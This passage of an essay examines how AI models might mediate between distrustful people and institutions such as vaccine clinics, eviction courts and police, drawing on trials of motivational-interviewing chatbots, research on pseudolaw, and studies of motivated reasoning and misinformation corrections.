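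*A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* (Seal, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared five US veterans' health facilities where staff were offered similar training with five others. Among 338,718 patients, the training had no significant effect on Covid vaccination. Some sessions lasted only ten minutes and few staff came to the monthly follow-ups, so the trial is better evidence against brief training than against skilled interviewing.

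*Addressing vaccine hesitancy* (Labbé, Bacon and colleagues, 2025) pooled the randomised trials available by late 2022. Across 55 trials, people educated about vaccines were 10% more likely to get vaccinated than people given usual care. The estimate for motivational interviewing was 7%, but it came from four low-quality trials, and the margin of error ran from a 22% fall to a 45% rise. The evidence doesn't show that a sympathetic interview persuades more people than plain information. A mediator needs another reason to prefer the interview, such as that a parent may leave knowing of a clinic they can use.

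### When the interviewer is a chatbot

ChatGPT doesn't reliably show empathy by default. It appealed to empathy in 52% of conversations about flu vaccination and 6% of those about climate change in a study of 149 people, *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*.

Language models can, when instructed, write replies like a good counsellor's. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, took transcripts of 34 real sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients, and had three models write their own version of each of the psychiatrist's remarks. On a standard scoring system for motivational interviewing, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. But the patients' words were fixed, so the study can't show how a patient would have responded to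 the model. The psychiatrist's typical remark was 7 words long, while the models' typical remarks were 27 to about 46 words long.

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 915 US adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to use motivational interviewing. Others read one AI-written message tailored to their age and gender, a leaflet by medical experts, or an unrelated story. Both AI formats raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for the leaflet. The trial detected no advantage of the conversation over the single message, but it could not establish that the two were equally effective.

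The chatbot wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation and the user wrote 88. It taught in 65% of its turns and asked about feelings in 22%. The conversations were much closer to lectures than interviews, which may be why conversation added so little.

Two other results from this trial are more promising for mediation. The chatbot worked better on people with low trust in the CDC, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis that tested many such differences. People who used either AI format also felt more comfortable discussing screening with their doctor.

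Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the idea over a longer period in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*. They randomly assigned 177 Hong Kong adults who were hesitant about Covid vaccines to one of two groups. For five weeks, one group worked through online lessons and discussed each with a chatbot called Auricle, which used motivational interviewing. The other group received weekly messages with links to government websites.

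The assistant had no significant effect on vaccine hesitancy, the main outcome, but it did affect some secondary outcomes. Immediately after the programme, readiness to have a Covid vaccine rose from 2.65 to 4.47 out of 10 in the Auricle group and from 2.44 to 3.09 in the other group. Trust in the government's vaccine information rose from 41 to 56 out of 100 with Auricle and from 42 to 44 without it. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and neither was significant three or six months later.

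Even the short-term gains are hard to attribute to the interviewing. The Auricle group had different lessons as well as a chatbot, including one on what the government had done during the pandemic. The researchers also removed extreme results from their main analysis, although they report that a second analysis supported their findings. 78% of participants had already had three doses, many presumably because an employer or government required it, so the trial provides little evidence about people who refuse vaccines altogether.

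Auricle followed a script and could not answer questions outside its scope. One user called its conversations repetitive, like "an infinite loop". Current assistants would be much less repetitive. Another participant wanted help with contacting the hospital and making appointments for elderly users rather than more news. None of these trials tested this practical kind of mediation.

### "You don't have to trust the government"

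A mediator could also acknowledge distrust before presenting facts. Wolsko and Marino (2026), in *Incorporating public values into public health communications*, tested this on 1,170 unvaccinated US adults in two surveys in spring 2021. Everyone read the same page about Covid vaccines, with information from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and the CDC. Some first saw, in large bold type, a slogan the researchers had written after focus groups with hesitant adults.

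One slogan was "You don't have to trust the government, here are the facts". In the first survey, people who saw it rated their likelihood of getting vaccinated at 4.33 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.82 for people who saw no slogan. In the second survey the averages were 3.78 and 3.31. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

The slogan had less effect on trust. Average distrust of vaccines, the government and the health system was 3.65 out of 7 with the slogan and 3.91 without it in the first survey, and 4.26 and 4.37 in the second. Neither difference was significant, nor was the slogan's effect on parents' plans to vaccinate a child. Only a more combative slogan, "COVID and politicians: Don't tread on me", significantly reduced distrust, from 4.37 to 3.84, and it also made parents more willing to vaccinate their children. "It's your life, it's your choice" had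 no significant effect on any measure, which suggests that just reminding people of their freedom to choose doesn't achieve much.

The participants were online workers who earned a dollar for a short survey, and they were younger and better educated than the average US adult. Those in the second survey were also less hesitant. Among people who saw no slogan, 12% said they would definitely refuse the vaccine, compared with 30% of unvaccinated adults in a national poll at the time. Nobody checked whether participants later got vaccinated. The experiment shows that acknowledging distrust needn't put people off, but it is weak evidence that doing so changes their behavior.

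Other kinds of affirmation can backfire. In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) asked parents to reflect on their most important personal values, a technique meant to make people less defensive. It did not raise intentions to vaccinate among parents with negative attitudes to vaccines, and may have lowered them. The exercise had nothing to do with the parents' complaints about vaccines or doctors, whereas a mediator's acknowledgement should at least address the user's actual complaint.

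### Distrusters and sceptics

Two people can refuse the same vaccine for different reasons, and so may need different conversations. In *Characteristics of persons with varying vaccination personas*, Cottler, Rosales and colleagues (2025) asked 5,538 people in several US states which of five statements described them best. They classed those who chose "I do not trust the system" as System Distrusters and those who doubted the need for vaccines as Skeptics.

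| | Skeptics | System Distrusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone surveyed | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Trust a doctor or other health worker most on vaccines | 45.5% | 28.9% |
| Trust only themselves | 24.9% | 43.4% |
| Have had a Covid vaccine | 52.5% | 30.2% |
| Up to date on other vaccines | 60.0% | 47.7% |

A mediator can suggest that many Skeptics talk with their doctor about how likely the disease is and what it does. The same suggestion will fail with many System Distrusters, who may want original data they can check and a way to get the vaccine without dealing with people they dislike. Yet over a quarter of System Distrusters still trust a health worker most, so an assistant has to ask users whom they trust, because ruling out doctors whenever someone says "I don't trust the system" will also be wrong fairly often.

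A further 10% of people chose a statement about the vaccine making them ill and unable to work. Talking to them about corruption or the scientific consensus would not address this concern, since they may instead need an appointment before a day off.

Cottler and colleagues recommend reaching System Distrusters through religious leaders, whom they say this group trusts most, but in their own figures only 6.8% of the group named a religious or community leader. That is more than in any other group but far fewer than named a doctor. The survey teams recruited many participants at churches, libraries and other outreach venues, so the percentages don't describe the whole country.

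### Whether the sympathy is manipulation

Someone who affirms a parent's distrust in order to get a child vaccinated may be manipulating the parent. Some of the Romanian doctors compared both interview methods to sales techniques and spoke of using them to "manipulate" patients in the right direction. Wolsko and Marino warn against using their own findings as a simple tool of persuasion.

Motivational interviewing is especially open to the charge of hidden steering when the subject is vaccines. A man who asks a counsellor for help with his drinking has already chosen the goal, but a hesitant parent hasn't chosen to vaccinate. If an assistant encourages every remark in favour and ignores the others, it is steering the parent while appearing only to listen. It can avoid this by saying early that it thinks vaccination is the safer choice, and by taking the parent's reasons against as seriously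 as the reasons for. That may make the technique less effective, but an honest assistant has to accept that.

The acknowledgement also has to be true. One doctor trained in motivational interviewing said he no longer contradicts patients and always tells them "Yes, it's true" before mentioning another side. If the patient has just said that the vaccine causes infertility, this is a lie, even if he means it kindly. The government slogan is untrue in a subtler way, because its writers told readers they didn't have to trust the government and then gave them information that came partly from the CDC. To make the slogan true, they would have had to use facts that readers could confirm elsewhere.

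An assistant can ask itself whether it would still make the concession if doing so made the parent less likely to vaccinate. If it wouldn't, it is making the concession only to persuade, which Anthropic's rule against manipulating users would forbid. Insincere sympathy may not be very useful either. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, AI's effectiveness against conspiracy theories came from facts and evidence.

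An assistant that sides with every user also gives them no information about whether their complaints are justified. Suppose 1,000 people bring an assistant a complaint about a clinic, and 600 of the complaints are justified. If the assistant sides with everyone, the chance that a user's complaint is justified stays at 60% after the assistant agrees. If it sides with 90% of the justified complaints and 20% of the others, it agrees with 620 people, of whom 540 have justified complaints, so its agreement raises the chance to 87%.

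Clinicians face a similar problem when they have to admit medical errors. In the study behind *CandorMD* (2026), a system for training them to do this, clinicians described going through the facts they know and warned that well-meant but premature conclusions can damage trust. An assistant knows less about the parent's visit than the clinic does, so it should be at least as careful. It can honestly say, "If she laughed at that question, she was wrong to." But "That clinic doesn't care about your child" is a guess, and "I know how that feels" claims an experience the assistant hasn't had.

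The assistant should also say what its concession covers. The nurse's laughter is a good reason to want a different nurse, but it has almost no bearing on whether the vaccine is safe. An assistant that warmly agrees with the first point and never mentions the second leaves the parent with a false impression.

### Whether the institution deserves another chance

Users and institutions sometimes shouldn't reconcile, but mediation seems to assume that they should. A mediator who had improved relations between the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study and the Public Health Service's doctors would have helped the doctors keep deceiving them. A parent who learns that the CDC's autism page changed on a politician's orders doesn't need to understand the agency's point of view before disregarding the page.

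Mediation can also harm other people. If assistants talk every insulted parent into going back to a rude clinic, the clinic has less reason to change, because parents who leave or complain put some pressure on it. A skilful mediator could remove that pressure while making everyone involved feel better.

A defender can reply that the aim is to get the child good care, and that repairing the relationship is worthwhile only if it helps do that. On this view, leaving is an acceptable outcome. The assistant should suggest returning to the clinic if the problem was one bad afternoon, a different practice if the staff are routinely contemptuous, and a regulator or a lawyer if someone has been harmed. It should also tell the parent that a clinic's own complaints office may do little more than apologise, and that getting an investigation may require writing to an outside body.

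This reply works, but it means that the assistant has to base its mediation on a judgement about the evidence. It has to look at the institution's record and the evidence to tell an isolated lapse from a pattern of abuse, or a sound vaccine policy from a corrupted one. Otherwise it will treat every conflict as a misunderstanding.

### A reply to the parent who was laughed at

The assistant would begin with a question or two, such as what the parent had asked, what the nurse had said, or whether anything like it had happened there before. It would keep the questions short and let the parent do most of the talking.

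Suppose the parent says that their baby had a fever the night after a vaccination, that the nurse laughed when they asked about it, and that they haven't been back. The assistant would say that the question was sensible and that, if this is how it went, the nurse should have answered it. It might add that fever is a common reaction, so nurses hear the question often, which could explain the laugh without excusing it. Then it would answer the question and explain which temperatures and symptoms mean that a baby needs a doctor quickly.

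The assistant would say it thinks getting the remaining vaccines is the safer choice, and that the nurse's manners don't change this. It would ask whether the parent has other worries about the vaccines and offer the evidence on any they name. If the baby's reaction was more serious than a fever, it would tell the parent to discuss the reaction with a doctor before the next dose.

Finally, the assistant would ask what would make another appointment bearable. The parent could request a different nurse, see the family doctor, or try another practice or a public vaccination clinic. The assistant could write three questions to bring and draft a short complaint, which the parent could send whether or not they go back. If the parent wants to think about it, the assistant would mention which dose is due next and when, without pressing further.

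All of this depends on the parent's freedom to go somewhere else. The tenant with a summons can't ask for a more sympathetic court.

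## Courts and police, whose decisions bind people who distrust them

A patient who distrusts a doctor can usually ignore the advice, but if a tenant ignores an eviction summons, the court will go ahead without them, and a sheriff may later remove them. An assistant should tell the tenant without hedging what the court will do, and it can do so without judging whether the court is fair.

### Reasons to believe and duties to act

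Someone has epistemic authority when their statements give others a reason to believe them, and practical authority when their instructions give others a duty to follow them. States usually back such duties with force. A weather forecaster has only epistemic authority. A traffic officer has practical authority, so a driver who is waved to the left has to turn left even if they are sure that the other road is clear.

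A judge's ruling can combine a factual finding with an order that is binding even if the finding is false. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final." For example, a judge's finding that a tenant owes $3,000 in rent may be wrong, but the tenant is still bound by the order to pay until a court changes it.

Some philosophers doubt that courts have all the authority they claim. Raz, whose test of legitimate authority supports deference to experts, denied that people have a general moral duty to obey the law, even in a decent state. A tenant facing eviction may agree with him, but an assistant can predict what the sheriff will do without settling that dispute. It can say that it doesn't know whether the judge favours landlords, but that a tenant who misses the hearing will very probably lose.

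### If the tenant stays at home

When a defendant doesn't respond to a claim or come to the hearing, the court can give a default judgment, deciding for the other side without hearing from the defendant. In an eviction case, the judge may check the landlord's paperwork, but if the rent figure is wrong, nobody will be there to point it out. The judgment lets the landlord have an officer remove the tenant, and it may add a debt for rent and court costs.

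Before discussing corruption at any length, the assistant should find out the tenant's deadline by asking where they live, when the summons arrived and what it tells them to do. California gives most tenants ten court days to file a written answer, while courts in some other places simply set a hearing date.

Going to the hearing makes sense even for a tenant who is right to distrust the judge. Suppose the landlord claims $3,000 and the tenant has receipts for $900 of it. Even if the tenant sees only a 20% chance that the judge will look at the receipts, bringing them is worth $180 on average, which may cover a morning's lost wages. Going may also help the tenant keep the home or agree with the landlord on another month to move.

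A tenant can go to court without accepting that the court is fair. But in many places, a tenant who goes loses the objection that the landlord never properly delivered the summons unless they raise it at the start.

Which route the tenant should take depends on the complaint.

| What the tenant thinks is wrong | Where to take it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The rent figure, the eviction notice or the landlord's failure to make repairs | The hearing | The debt, or whether the eviction goes ahead |
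| The judge has a personal stake or has shown bias | A request for recusal, usually before the hearing | Which judge decides |
| The judge got the law wrong | An appeal, often within days | The ruling |
| The judge was abusive or dishonest | The body that disciplines judges | The judge's position, but rarely the ruling |
| The eviction rules are unjust | Tenants' groups and legislators | The law for later tenants |

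Recusal means that a judge steps aside. To get it, the tenant needs specific evidence, such as a business connection between the judge and the landlord. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a judge's rulings alone almost never prove bias, so a list of cases that other tenants lost won't be enough. Some American states let each side reject one judge without proving anything, which may suit this tenant better.

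Appeal courts mostly review what happened at the first hearing, so a tenant who expects an unfair judge has an extra reason to attend, hand over copies of receipts and object aloud if the judge ignores them. An appeal alone may not stop the eviction, so the tenant may also have to ask for a stay, an order that puts the eviction on hold.

A tenant who has missed the hearing can ask the court to set aside the default judgment. They usually need a good reason for their absence, such as never having received the summons, and often a defence as well. Believing that the court is corrupt does not count as a good reason.

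The assistant should try hard to get the tenant a lawyer. James Greiner, Cassandra Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy randomly assigned tenants in a Massachusetts district court to full representation or to limited help, such as advice on filling in forms, which is closer to what an assistant offers. Their paper, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), reports that about two-thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A companion study in a housing court found no clear difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the court and the lawyers.

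### Fair treatment and acceptance

A tenant who attends the hearing may still reject the result. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that whether people accept a decision depends heavily on procedural justice, the fairness of the process. People tend to call a process fair if they could tell their side, the decision-maker seemed neutral and sincere, and officials treated them with respect.

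Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom answered again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, and legitimacy predicted reported compliance better than fear of punishment did. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether the authorities had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

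The link between fair treatment by police and obeying the law is a correlation. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in a 2017 review that researchers had not shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law, since people who already trust the police may remember the same traffic stop as fairer. Experiments have also had mixed results on whether fairer treatment improves attitudes toward police. At roadside breath tests in Queensland, drivers thought better of officers who followed a script that explained the test and invited questions. In a similar trial in Scotland, the approach lowered drivers' trust in the officers who had stopped them.

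Another criticism is that a process that seems fair can make people content with a bad decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Students who could comment only after the target was final still thought the process was fairer than students who could not comment at all did. The legal scholar Monica Bell (2017) argues that in many poor Black neighbourhoods, distrust comes from a shared history of the law failing to protect people, and that more courteous officers won't repair it.

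An assistant should therefore ask about the tenant's treatment and the ruling separately. The judge's manner doesn't show whether they applied the law correctly or considered the tenant's $900 of receipts. If Tyler is right, helping the tenant prepare a two-minute account of their side may also make the hearing more bearable. That help is worth giving, but it shouldn't stop the assistant from recommending an appeal when the ruling looks wrong.

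### Formulas that are supposed to defeat a court

A tenant searching online for a way out may find pseudolaw, a set of legal-sounding theories in which the right words free a person from a court's authority. *Pseudolaw and sovereign citizens* (Hobbs, 2026), a paper for the New South Wales parliament, describes the main ones. In the "strawman" theory, a birth certificate creates an artificial person, whose name appears in capital letters, and only this artificial person owes debts. Another treats law as a contract that anyone can refuse by saying "I do not consent". No court in any country has accepted these arguments.

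The best-known decision on the subject came from a divorce in Alberta. In *Meads v. Meads* (2012), Dennis Meads's wife of 31 years asked the court to appoint a judge to manage the case because he was not cooperating. He replied that the court had no authority to grant a divorce or order him to pay support, and he walked out of the hearing. According to *After the Hammer* (Netolitzky, 2019), he had also written a contract that treated two spellings of his name as separate parties, one of which would pay the support from a $100 billion government account.

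Associate Chief Justice John Rooke granted the wife's request and used the occasion to write a 736-paragraph guide to pseudolaw for other judges. He recommended rejecting defective documents, fining the people who file them and making them pay more of the other side's legal costs. Meads then dropped the theories and hired a lawyer for a time. The divorce became final in 2017 under ordinary Canadian law.

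Netolitzky, a lawyer who worked for the same court, judges the guide a success but lists its errors. The guide missed about three-quarters of the earlier Canadian decisions now known. It also described one group, the Freemen-on-the-Land, as having right-wing overtones, but later research found them mostly left-leaning. An assistant that guesses a user's politics from a pseudolegal phrase could easily make the same mistake.

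Many people come to pseudolaw with a practical problem such as a debt, an eviction or a summons. Hobbs cites a survey in which more than a quarter of Australians had a substantial legal problem each year, and the justice system helped resolve only 3% to 4% of those problems. "Gurus" sell templates and seminars to people who can't afford a lawyer. Their customers can end up much worse off. One small parking fine grew to more than $2,000, and in 2025 a court in Western Australia jailed two adherents of pseudolaw for 30 days for contempt.

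Pseudolaw would not help the tenant even if its history of law were correct. If every judge since 1900 had taken office under the wrong seal, the sheriff would still carry out today's order, because the sheriff follows the court regardless of which constitutional theory is right.

### Filings written with AI

In *Pseudolaw and the illusion of legal meaning*, the legal scholar Joe McIntyre (2025) argues that pseudolaw and generative AI both produce text with the form of legal reasoning, which users mistake for the substance. ScienceBlog quotes him as saying that people now use language models to write pseudolegal documents and even submissions during hearings. McIntyre's comparison suits early chatbots, which often invented cases, better than current models, which can explain why the strawman theory fails. The greater danger now is that a model able to explain this will write a pseudolegal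 document anyway because the user asked.

Courts have punished people without lawyers mainly for invented citations, which are a different problem from pseudolaw. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan warned Paul Kimmel to check his citations, and in December the judge fined him $2,900 for misleading filings, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). Other judges have been more lenient. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* notes that a federal appeals court declined to impose a sanction in January 2026. An Australian court dismissed the claim of a man who had put "blind faith" in an AI "legal expert", but he had also disobeyed an order to produce his documents, according to TheLawyerMag's *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim*.

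AI can also help people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to write motions in an international custody dispute and won an order from a US Supreme Court justice in December 2025.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. In a smaller sample of civil-rights and other statutory cases, complaints whose style suggested AI cited more law than the others but were no more likely to win. Courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

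These figures don't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use it. Cohen-Sasson also inferred AI use from writing style. The study covered people who sue in federal court, while most tenants facing eviction are defendants in state or local courts. Still, a polished document isn't a reliable sign that a tenant has a strong defence.

### When the tenant asks for a pseudolegal document

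Suppose the tenant pastes in a "notice of non-consent" from a guru's website and asks the assistant to fill it in before the hearing. The assistant should say at once that no court has accepted such a notice, and that sending it instead of a proper answer may lead to a default judgment. It should then offer to write that answer.

Whether the assistant should also complete the notice is a harder question, because the case belongs to the tenant, who may go back to the guru if it refuses. OpenAI permits an assistant to argue a case on request, and one of its examples is an essay in favour of limiting buildings to three storeys. That permission doesn't settle the question, because the tenant could lose their home over a court filing, whereas an essay commits nobody to anything. The filing also takes up the time of clerks who have other people's cases to deal with. Rooke held that lawyers have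 a duty not to give such documents a formal appearance. An assistant isn't an officer of the court, but its formatting would do the same harm. It should decline to prepare the notice for filing but still be willing to explain the theory to anyone curious about it.

The rest of the conversation depends on why the tenant wants the notice. *Know Your Pseudolaw Adherent* (Hobbs, Young and McIntyre, 2025) distinguishes naïve litigants, "mercenaries" who use the arguments tactically, true believers and gurus, and recommends that judges respond to each differently. A plain explanation may be enough for a naïve tenant. In one Queensland case, a woman had copied pseudolegal text into a letter to the police without understanding it. She admitted the mistake, and a tribunal reversed the decision to revoke her weapons licence. A tenant who mainly wants delay can ask for an adjournment or a payment plan.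 With a true believer, the assistant could suggest filing an ordinary defence as well, in case the judge rejects the theory.

The assistant should also look for a real claim. In 2022 a New Zealand judge found a claim for breach of contract in submissions described, in a passage Hobbs quotes, as "steeped in sovereign citizen theory". The person who wrote them couldn't afford competent counsel. If the tenant's notice mentions a broken boiler on page nine, the assistant can put that complaint on page one of the proper answer.

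### When calling the police carries a risk

The tenant gains by dealing with the court, but some people have good reason to avoid officials. For example, a woman without legal immigration status may have a partner who hits her and tells her that the police will deport her if she calls them. He has an obvious motive to say so, but he may be right.

Many people share her fear. In *Insecure Communities* (2013), Nik Theodore surveyed 2,004 Latino adults in four large US counties. Of those without legal status, 70% said they would be less likely to report a crime against them because officers might ask about immigration. The survey did not measure whether people actually reported fewer crimes. The risk varies by place, because some US police forces have agreements to help enforce immigration law and others limit their cooperation. An assistant that only tells her to call the police ignores this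 risk, and if it promises that she will be safe from deportation, it may be wrong.

It can offer other places to start:

- A domestic-violence hotline or shelter can help her plan how to leave, often without asking about her status.
- An immigration lawyer can tell her what a police report would mean for her before she makes one.
- A court can order her partner to stay away, and she can usually apply for the order herself. The US government lifted limits on immigration arrests at courthouses in January 2025, so she should ask the lawyer whether she can attend by video.
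- If she is married to a US citizen or permanent resident, she may be able to apply for legal status without her husband's help or a police report. Another route, the U visa, requires an official to certify that she helped with an investigation, and a cap of 10,000 a year means a long wait.

A hotline can't restrain a violent man, so if an attack is happening or about to happen, emergency services may still be her best choice despite the risk. The assistant should also ask early whether her partner can read her messages.

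Tenants may hesitate to call the police because they fear eviction, whatever their immigration status. Matthew Desmond and Nicol Valdez (2013) studied a Milwaukee rule that let the police penalise landlords whose properties had too many emergency calls. Nearly a third of the citations involved domestic violence, and landlords often responded by evicting the woman who had called. US law now restricts such penalties in many places, but a frightened tenant is unlikely to know that.

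### Councils of elders and private settlements

People who can't rely on courts or police sometimes settle disputes in other ways. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example in which a user asks what jirgas are and whether Afghans still use them. The preferred answer describes them as councils of elders that resolve disputes under customary law. It says that people value jirgas as locally trusted, especially where formal courts are hard to reach, and that critics have faulted some rulings for breaching national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects as judgmental an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas.

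The preferred answer is better, partly because the other one compares real councils with ideal courts. The 2007 Afghanistan Human Development Report estimated that councils settled more than 80% of the country's disputes, at a time when many people thought the state's judges were slow and corrupt. Since 2021, the alternative to a jirga has been a Taliban court. A council can be cheap and quick, and its members know both families, who have to keep living near each other.

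But the answer is vague about whom a jirga's rulings can harm. Jirga members are usually men, and some jirgas have ordered a family to give a girl in marriage as compensation for a killing, a practice called *baad*. Pressure from neighbours can make it dangerous to refuse a ruling, and there may be nowhere to appeal. "Locally trusted" may describe the elders' view better than the girl's. If the user asked about *baad*, OpenAI's exception for fundamental human rights violations would rule out a neutral answer. A woman who asks whether to report a beating to the elders needs to know how they have treated other women, just as the tenant needs to know how the judge has treated other tenants.

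A jirga has practical authority where the people in a dispute, and their neighbours, act on what it decides. The "common law courts" that some pseudolaw groups set up lack that authority. Hobbs describes about 50 people who met in Canberra in 2025 and used the wording of a court to "indict" 266 officials for treason. Nobody outside the room obeyed the group, and the indictments had no effect on the officials.

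The tenant can also use informal justice, for example by asking a community mediator to help work out a repayment plan. The landlord has to agree to take part, and may see no reason to if they expect to win in court. If the two reach a deal, the tenant should get it in writing and check with the court that the hearing has been cancelled. Otherwise the landlord could still get a default judgment.

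## Whether evidence persuades people who distrust its source

A tenant is bound by a court's order even if they distrust the judge, but a parent who distrusts the health agency can leave their child unvaccinated. Whether the child is vaccinated therefore depends on what the parent believes. If evidence can't persuade people who distrust its source, an assistant that goes through forty vaccine studies with the parent is wasting its effort.

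### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

The main reason to expect evidence not to persuade people who distrust its source is motivated reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory and the evidence for support. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification they think would satisfy a neutral observer.

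In one experiment, people read an article claiming that caffeine raised women's risk of a disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men's caffeine consumption made no difference to how convincing they found it. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the disease as serious.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan extended this idea to groups. He uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for dismissing evidence because accepting it would put a person at odds with their group. Kahan points out that this can serve the person's interests. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the voter may lose friends by holding the wrong one. The argument fits the parent less well, because the parent's belief decides whether their own child gets the vaccine. Still, a parent whose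 friends all refuse vaccines may lose some of them by changing their mind.

Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested the theory in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) by asking 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results. In one version, the table showed what happened to patients' rashes with and without a new skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many people notice the large 223 and conclude that the cream works, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. People who were good with numbers got this right more often.

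Other participants saw the same numbers, relabeled to compare crime in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that hadn't. People were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 points among the most numerate. Kahan thinks numerate people did the harder calculation only when the answer that seemed right at first glance went against their politics.

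If he were right, the best-educated users would be the hardest to persuade of an unwelcome finding. But the result about skill hasn't held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for it in a large, representative US sample and didn't find it (*No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 2023).

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic difficulty in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). Suppose two people read the same report by climate scientists, and only one changes their mind. The other may be protecting a belief they like, or they may want the truth as much as the first person does but think climate scientists are unreliable. Both explanations predict that this person will dismiss the report, so watching them dismiss it can't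 show which is correct. The second explanation requires no bias, as the earlier calculation with three listeners showed.

Kahan's experiment is harder to explain by distrust, since participants only had to say what the table showed. But the sensible habit of double-checking surprising figures could produce the same result. A shopkeeper will recount a till that is $500 short but not one that balances. Someone who already thinks, perhaps for good reasons, that gun bans reduce crime will look harder at a table that seems to contradict this. Kunda's caffeine study is better evidence of motivation, because the heavy consumers' doubts depended on how bad the news was.

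An assistant can get some idea whether a user's objection is about the source by citing a different one and seeing whether the objection changes. A parent who distrusts the CDC may accept the same finding from Danish researchers. If the parent also dismisses the Danes and Kennedy's own stalled search for a link, they probably have some other reason for holding on to the belief, and another study is unlikely to help.

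A third explanation, from Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, is that people often believe false things because they don't stop to think. For *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), they had 3,446 people judge real and fake news headlines. People who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were better at spotting fake headlines, even ones that flattered their own party. If people mostly used reasoning to defend their side, good reasoners should have been worse at spotting those. In a later experiment, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links from unreliable sites and asked them to rate the accuracy of one headline. The users then shared news from somewhat better sources.

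Inattention probably explains a lot of careless sharing. A parent who has spent months reading about vaccines isn't inattentive, but may have thought hard about one side's arguments without ever seeing a good reply to them.

### The backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (2010), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. Participants read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives whose article included a correction became more confident that Iraq had the weapons. For some years, many people who wrote about misinformation believed that corrections could have this effect.

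Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections of 52 political claims on more than 10,000 people. They report in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that none backfired, even though they chose subjects where a backfire seemed likely. Nyhan himself has since written that the effect is rare and can't explain why false beliefs last.

Parents can give up a false belief about vaccines without changing the decision they based on it. In a 2014 study called *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues gave 1,759 American parents various messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. CDC material refuting a link with autism made parents less likely to believe in the link, but those who thought worst of vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Kathryn Haglin (2017) ran a similar experiment on flu vaccines and found no such drop, so an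 assistant shouldn't assume that corrections generally make these parents less willing to vaccinate.

Corrections can also have little effect. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies of corrections of scientific misinformation and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) defends pooling two measures: how far a correction lowers a false belief, and how much of the false belief persists afterwards. Pooling them has some merit as a way to compare many experiments. But a correction can greatly reduce a false belief without eliminating it, so a combined average is a poor guide to whether correcting people is worthwhile.

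The usual methods of debunking conspiracy theories modestly reduced belief in an analysis covering 28,000 people, which Dolan reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (2026). Fact-checking and alternative explanations were among the better approaches.

### Arguing with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory

People can believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. One person doubts the official account of 9/11 because of how a building fell, another because of something a witness said. A leaflet gives both the same answer, which may not address either person's doubts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't respond to each believer's own reasons, which a language model can do.

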